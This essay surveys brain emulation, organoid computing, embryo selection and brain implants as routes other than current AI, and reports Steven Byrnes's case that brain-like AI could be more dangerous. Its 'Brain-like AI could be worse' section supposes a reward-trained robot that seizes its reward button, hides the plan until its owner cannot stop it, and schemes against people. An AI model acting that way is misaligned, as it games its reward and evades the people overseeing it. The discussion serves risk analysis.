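| Animal | Neurons | Mapping at the level of single connections |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
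| Fruit fly | About 167,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that in September 2026 an international team published a map of 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections in a male fruit fly. FlyWire's 2024 map of a female fly's brain has 139,255 neurons but leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

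Seven electron microscopes ran for about a year to photograph the male fly's nervous system. Software did most of the tracing, but Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* that people spent 44 years of working time correcting it. Even so, only 40.1 percent of the connections the software detected run between two neurons that people had checked.

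At that pace, roughly 3,800 neurons per person per year, checking a mouse brain would take about 18,000 person-years and a human brain about 23 million. Better software should reduce these figures a lot. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron could be higher for mammals, whose neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's.

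Computers are a smaller obstacle. Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes one or two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest graphics chips of 2025 could hold. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, and AI companies already own far more than that. Getting the chips to exchange signals quickly enough would be harder.

The main difficulty is knowing what to simulate. Researchers published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the worm still reproduce only some specific behaviours. A wiring map usually doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, or how hormones and other chemicals change a neuron's behaviour. Recordings could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. *Functional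 connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the same piece of brain. Few other projects have both kinds of data from one animal.

These gaps matter when a company claims success. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, its model had more than 125,000 neurons and controlled a virtual body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had joined existing models of the brain and the body, apparently without a model of the nerve cord that connects them. If so, other software must have turned the brain model's signals into steps, and a video of the fly walking can't show how much the brain model contributed. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly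 been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and wants uploading to succeed, had told the company not to make the claim without very good evidence. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests.

### Would an emulated person be safer?

The argument for the safety of brain emulation is that an accurate emulation of a kind person should also be kind. Its makers wouldn't need to define human values or train them into a machine, because the emulation would copy them from the person. They could choose whom to scan, and people have long experience of judging character.

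But nobody has experience of a person who can make a thousand copies of himself. Emulations would run on digital computers, so they would have most of the advantages over people that Hinton finds worrying in digital AI. If 1,000 copies each ran at ten times human speed, they would do 10,000 years of thinking in a year. Many decent people have behaved badly after gaining much less power. Small errors in an emulation might also make it unstable in ways its friends wouldn't recognise. Whoever owned the computer could edit the emulation, restart it or force it to work.

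Brain emulation needs digital computers, so it is only partly an alternative to the present paradigm. It changes where the program comes from but keeps the digital machines and their ability to copy programs exactly. A society with only analog computers would probably have found emulation harder than we do.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom takes the case for emulation seriously but doubts that promoting it would reduce the danger from AI. He mainly worries that researchers would learn some of the brain's methods long before they could copy a whole brain, and could use those methods to build brain-like AI. Such AI would have some of the brain's abilities without any particular person's values. He considers it possibly more dangerous than AI designed from scratch, because its builders could combine the brain's methods without understanding why they work.

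The history of neural networks supports his view. McCulloch and Pitts's simplified neuron and Fukushima's neocognitron, modelled on the visual system of animals, both contributed to modern AI, while no one has yet fully emulated even a worm. Some scientists who map brains expect their work to contribute to AI too. In *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, Carlos Ribeiro, who worked on the map, told Live Science that the fly's wiring could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems.

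Bostrom also points out that emulated people could still build AI of another kind, so humanity would face a second dangerous transition after surviving the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI has a 30 percent chance of disaster, emulation has a 10 percent chance, and AI after emulation has a 20 percent chance because emulated people would be better prepared. The total risk by way of emulation is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent, slightly less than going straight to AI. But if half of all attempts at emulation produced brain-like AI first, and that AI had a 50 percent chance of causing disaster, the average risk would rise to 39 percent.

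Different numbers would reverse the result, and someone who thinks ordinary AI will almost certainly end in disaster might reasonably prefer to gamble on emulation. But there is little sign that emulation will arrive in time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

### Computing with living cells

Engineers can use real neurons instead of imitating them. They take skin or blood cells, turn them into stem cells and then into neurons, and grow the neurons on a plate of tiny electrodes. The electrodes stimulate the cells and detect their signals, so a computer can send the cells information and treat their activity as output. Some groups use a flat layer of cells, while others use *organoids*, small balls of tissue that develop some of the structure of a brain.

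The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published in 2022. They connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. A computer compared activity in two other regions of the dish and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.

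The cells received electrical feedback rather than an ordinary reward. When the paddle hit the ball, they received a short, regular burst of stimulation at all eight electrodes. When it missed, they received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. Kagan's group expected the neurons to organise themselves to make their input more predictable, which in this game meant hitting the ball.

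Each session lasted twenty minutes. The cells kept the ball in play longer in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five, while dishes without neurons did not improve. Neurons that played without the feedback didn't improve either, so receiving signals about the ball wasn't enough. But the rallies stayed short, and a person would have beaten the cells easily.

The result doesn't prove that the cells wanted predictable input, because random changes after each failure might have been enough to produce it, as in Ashby's homeostat. Random stimulation after a miss could have disrupted the pattern of activity that caused the miss. This would still be learning, but of a very simple kind.

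The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and about thirty neuroscientists and other researchers objected in the same journal the next year. Most people take sentience to mean the ability to feel, but Kagan's group had defined it as responding to sensory information through an adaptive internal process, a definition that a thermostat that learns its owner's habits comes close to meeting.

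Later work has been modest too. In 2023 researchers at Indiana University used an organoid to help tell eight speakers apart by their vowels. The system's accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 percent with training, but an ordinary program identified the speaker from the organoid's signals. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a computer with living neurons for about $35,000, and says the computer can keep the cells alive for up to six months. Organoids have no blood vessels, so the cells in the middle start to die once the organoid is more than a few millimetres across.

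Living neurons attract researchers mainly because the human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from few examples. In a comparison by Cortical Labs, neurons did better at Pong than three standard learning programs that were given no more practice than the neurons had. But a digital program can play millions of games overnight, so this advantage matters most where experience is hard to get.

A dish of neurons is safe at present because it can do so little. It is also a kind of mortal hardware, so it has the same protection against copying. But building a system from human cells doesn't give it human values. The neurons in DishBrain had no memories, no upbringing and nobody to care about, and a more capable version would learn whatever behavior its stimulation encouraged.

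The cells might also be harmed. DishBrain had nearly five times as many neurons as a fruit fly, although it lacked the fly's neural organisation, senses and body. In 2019 a group in California found that the electrical activity of organoids several months old resembled that of premature babies in some respects. This doesn't show that organoids feel anything, but no accepted test could rule it out. If larger organoids could suffer, a data centre full of them might cause suffering on a large scale, even if people had chosen the technology because it seemed safer.

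### Choosing embryos

Enhancement would make people more intelligent. Engelbart wanted to do this with software, but some researchers have studied changes to people themselves, such as embryo selection. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often has several embryos but can transfer only one or two. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic differences to predict a trait such as IQ. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest prediction.

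Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

This assumes that the laboratory can measure the whole genetic part. If the prediction captures only a tenth of the genetic variation among the embryos, the gain shrinks by the square root of a tenth, to about a third:

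| Embryos to choose from | Gain with perfect prediction (Shulman and Bostrom) | Gain if the prediction captures a tenth of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

Later estimates have been closer to the right-hand column. Ehud Karavani, Or Zuk and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the predictions then available would gain about 2.5 points. They also found that in large families the child predicted to be tallest usually wasn't. In 2024 the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics, which had a commercial interest in a high figure, was offering couples a gain of more than six points from a choice of ten embryos. That would require a prediction that captures more than a quarter of the genetic variation.

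Shulman and Bostrom's larger figures depend on a technique that doesn't exist yet. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs and sperm, make new embryos and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 65 points. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has produced a usable human egg this way. Predictions based on living people might also fail for gene combinations that no living person has.

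### Connecting brains to computers

Adults can't benefit from embryo selection, but they could have a brain implant. Electrodes in the brain detect the activity of nearby neurons, and software learns to translate it into cursor movements or words. In 2023 a group at Stanford University enabled a woman whose disease had left her unable to speak clearly to communicate at 62 words a minute, though about one word in four was wrong. A year later, a group at the University of California, Davis, reported more than 97 percent of words correct for a man with the same disease, at about half the speed. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had put its device into a dozen people by September 2025.

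These are impressive medical results, but healthy people already speak at about 160 words a minute. To be useful to them, an implant would have to do something that a voice, a keyboard and a screen can't. Bostrom doubted in 2014 that implants would do so, because our eyes already take in information much faster than we can think about it. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people act on only about ten bits a second, even when they are expertly typing or playing video games. If the speed of thought is the limit, a faster connection won't help much. Future implants might improve memory or attention directly, but nobody has shown a large, lasting gain in healthy people.

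### Should more capable people come before advanced AI?

Bostrom thinks there is a good argument for trying enhancement first. Smarter people would probably speed up both AI development and the work of making AI safe. But AI developers can make progress by trial and error, while safety researchers may have to foresee a problem that must not happen even once. Intelligence should help more with foresight than with trial and error. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt to the development of more capable AI, also suggest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that enhanced people might eventually work out how to make AI safe.

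Enhanced people would also be safer than AI in some ways, because they would grow up in families, take about twenty years to mature and be unable to copy themselves. But they could still be dangerous, because intelligence doesn't make people good. A small number of very capable people could design a pathogen or build dangerous AI sooner, and a government could select embryos for obedience as well as IQ.

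Time is a more immediate objection. A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053. The effect would also be small at first. If IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 0.135 percent of people score above 145. Raising the mean by three points would nearly double that share, to 0.256 percent. But only about 2.6 percent of American babies are born through IVF, so even if all their parents used selection, that generation of Americans would have only about 2 percent more people above 145.

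Enhancement would therefore arrive before advanced AI only if something else delayed AI for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, which is why they ask for the halt first. Enhancement is then something useful to do while AI is restricted, not a substitute for restricting it.

Inequality may be easier to deal with. Heliospect reportedly charged up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos, which few parents could afford. If rich families used selection for several generations, the differences could add up. Governments could pay for the tests, as some already do for IVF. That would spread the benefit but give the state more influence over which children people have.

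### Brain-like AI could be worse

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gave a more detailed version of Bostrom's worry about partial knowledge of the brain. He argued that the most dangerous AI will come from a new paradigm that learns the way the brain does. According to Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects language models to stop improving before they become truly dangerous and puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 90 percent.

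Byrnes starts from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has a similar structure throughout and, he thinks, runs one general learning method. The instructions for this method must be fairly short, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet people went from gathering food to building rockets without a new brain design. He concludes that there is a fairly simple, undiscovered learning method that is much more efficient than the one behind language models.

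He guesses that such AI would need less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² calculations. Ten of the graphics chips that companies bought in large numbers in 2023, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would finish in about two months. Tens of thousands of organisations could afford that. Limits on computing power of the kind Aguirre proposes would then be almost impossible to enforce, because inspectors would have to find equipment that fits in a cabinet instead of filling a data centre.

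Byrnes also expects little warning. A language model gets much of its ability by imitating human writing, so it becomes useful while still far from matching people at everything. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and might look like a toy until it was nearly as capable as a person. He thinks the step from there to AI far beyond human ability could take no more than two years and about 30 person-years of research.

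In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that the system would scheme against people and not be even "slightly nice" unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough. The system he has in mind learns by actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part, the actor, chooses what to do and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. Both learn from the reward that actually arrives.

Suppose the owner of a household robot presses a reward button whenever the robot does something helpful. The robot's critic predicts 5 units of reward from tidying the kitchen, and 5,000 from taking the button and pressing it continually. If nothing else affects its choice, the robot takes the button, and it has a reason to hide this plan until the owner can't stop it. A language model that has learned only to imitate people is less likely to do this, because most people in its training data would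 not.

Children also learn from reward, but most of them grow up caring about other people. Byrnes attributes this to inborn social drives, such as sympathy and a wish for approval, which come from parts of the brain outside the cortex. An engineer who copied only the cortex's learning method would build an intelligent system that lacked these drives. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI built like our brains would be easier to align with human values, but on Byrnes's view that depends on which part of the brain people copy.

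### Replies to Byrnes

Nobody has found the method that Byrnes expects. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century, and he admits they still disagree about what each of its layers does. A short genome doesn't prove that the method is easy to discover, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find instructions that work. Byrnes allows 5 to 25 years for the new paradigm to arrive and says it could take longer.

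He may also be underestimating the hardware needed. He thinks a good graphics card for video games might be enough to run and train such a system. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of such a card. He could be right if most of the connections are redundant or do jobs that an AI system doesn't need, but no one has shown this.

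Several rivals to the transformer, including state-space models, perform about as well as it does, but none has moved far ahead. This may mean that neural networks already use most of the important ideas and that further gains will come mainly from size. Or all these designs may share a limitation because they all learn mostly by imitating text. Language models have taken on longer tasks since Byrnes wrote, so his prediction that they will level off looks less likely, though this doesn't rule out a more efficient method.

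If language models keep improving, they may come to differ less from brain-like AI. Developers now train them by reinforcement as well as imitation, and *Foom & Doom 2* notes that many of the reasons for optimism about current models apply less and less. Anyone who finds Byrnes's robot worrying therefore has some reason to worry about the present paradigm too.

A more hopeful reply is that people could give brain-like AI the social drives of an unusually kind person. Byrnes doesn't consider this impossible, and he is less pessimistic about the problem than Yudkowsky, partly because an AI system might care about how it acts as well as about distant results. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* objects that such a preference might not last, because an AI system that refuses to commit murder could still build a successor that doesn't refuse. Byrnes answers that some preferences would carry over. If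 the system wants people to remain in control at every moment, it has a reason to want its successors to preserve that control. However, nobody knows how to train a preference like this reliably.

Even if Byrnes is wrong about the cortex, his argument weakens the claim that a new paradigm would be safer. Being different from language models isn't a reason to expect that. Byrnes complains that researchers looking for more powerful methods often describe their work as more controllable, robust or interpretable. A small prototype may really have these advantages, but they are little evidence about a capable version that learns new skills after testing ends.

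In 2023 he argued that brain maps could still reduce the danger from AI if they helped researchers understand the social drives before anyone worked out the cortex's learning method. A funder could, for example, pay for a map of the mouse's hypothalamus, which helps control drives such as hunger and aggression, before paying for more of its cortex. This would be differential technological development within a single science, and it faces the difficulty Nielsen described, because the same microscopes and software can map both regions. So far the largest detailed map of a mouse's brain is of the visual cortex.
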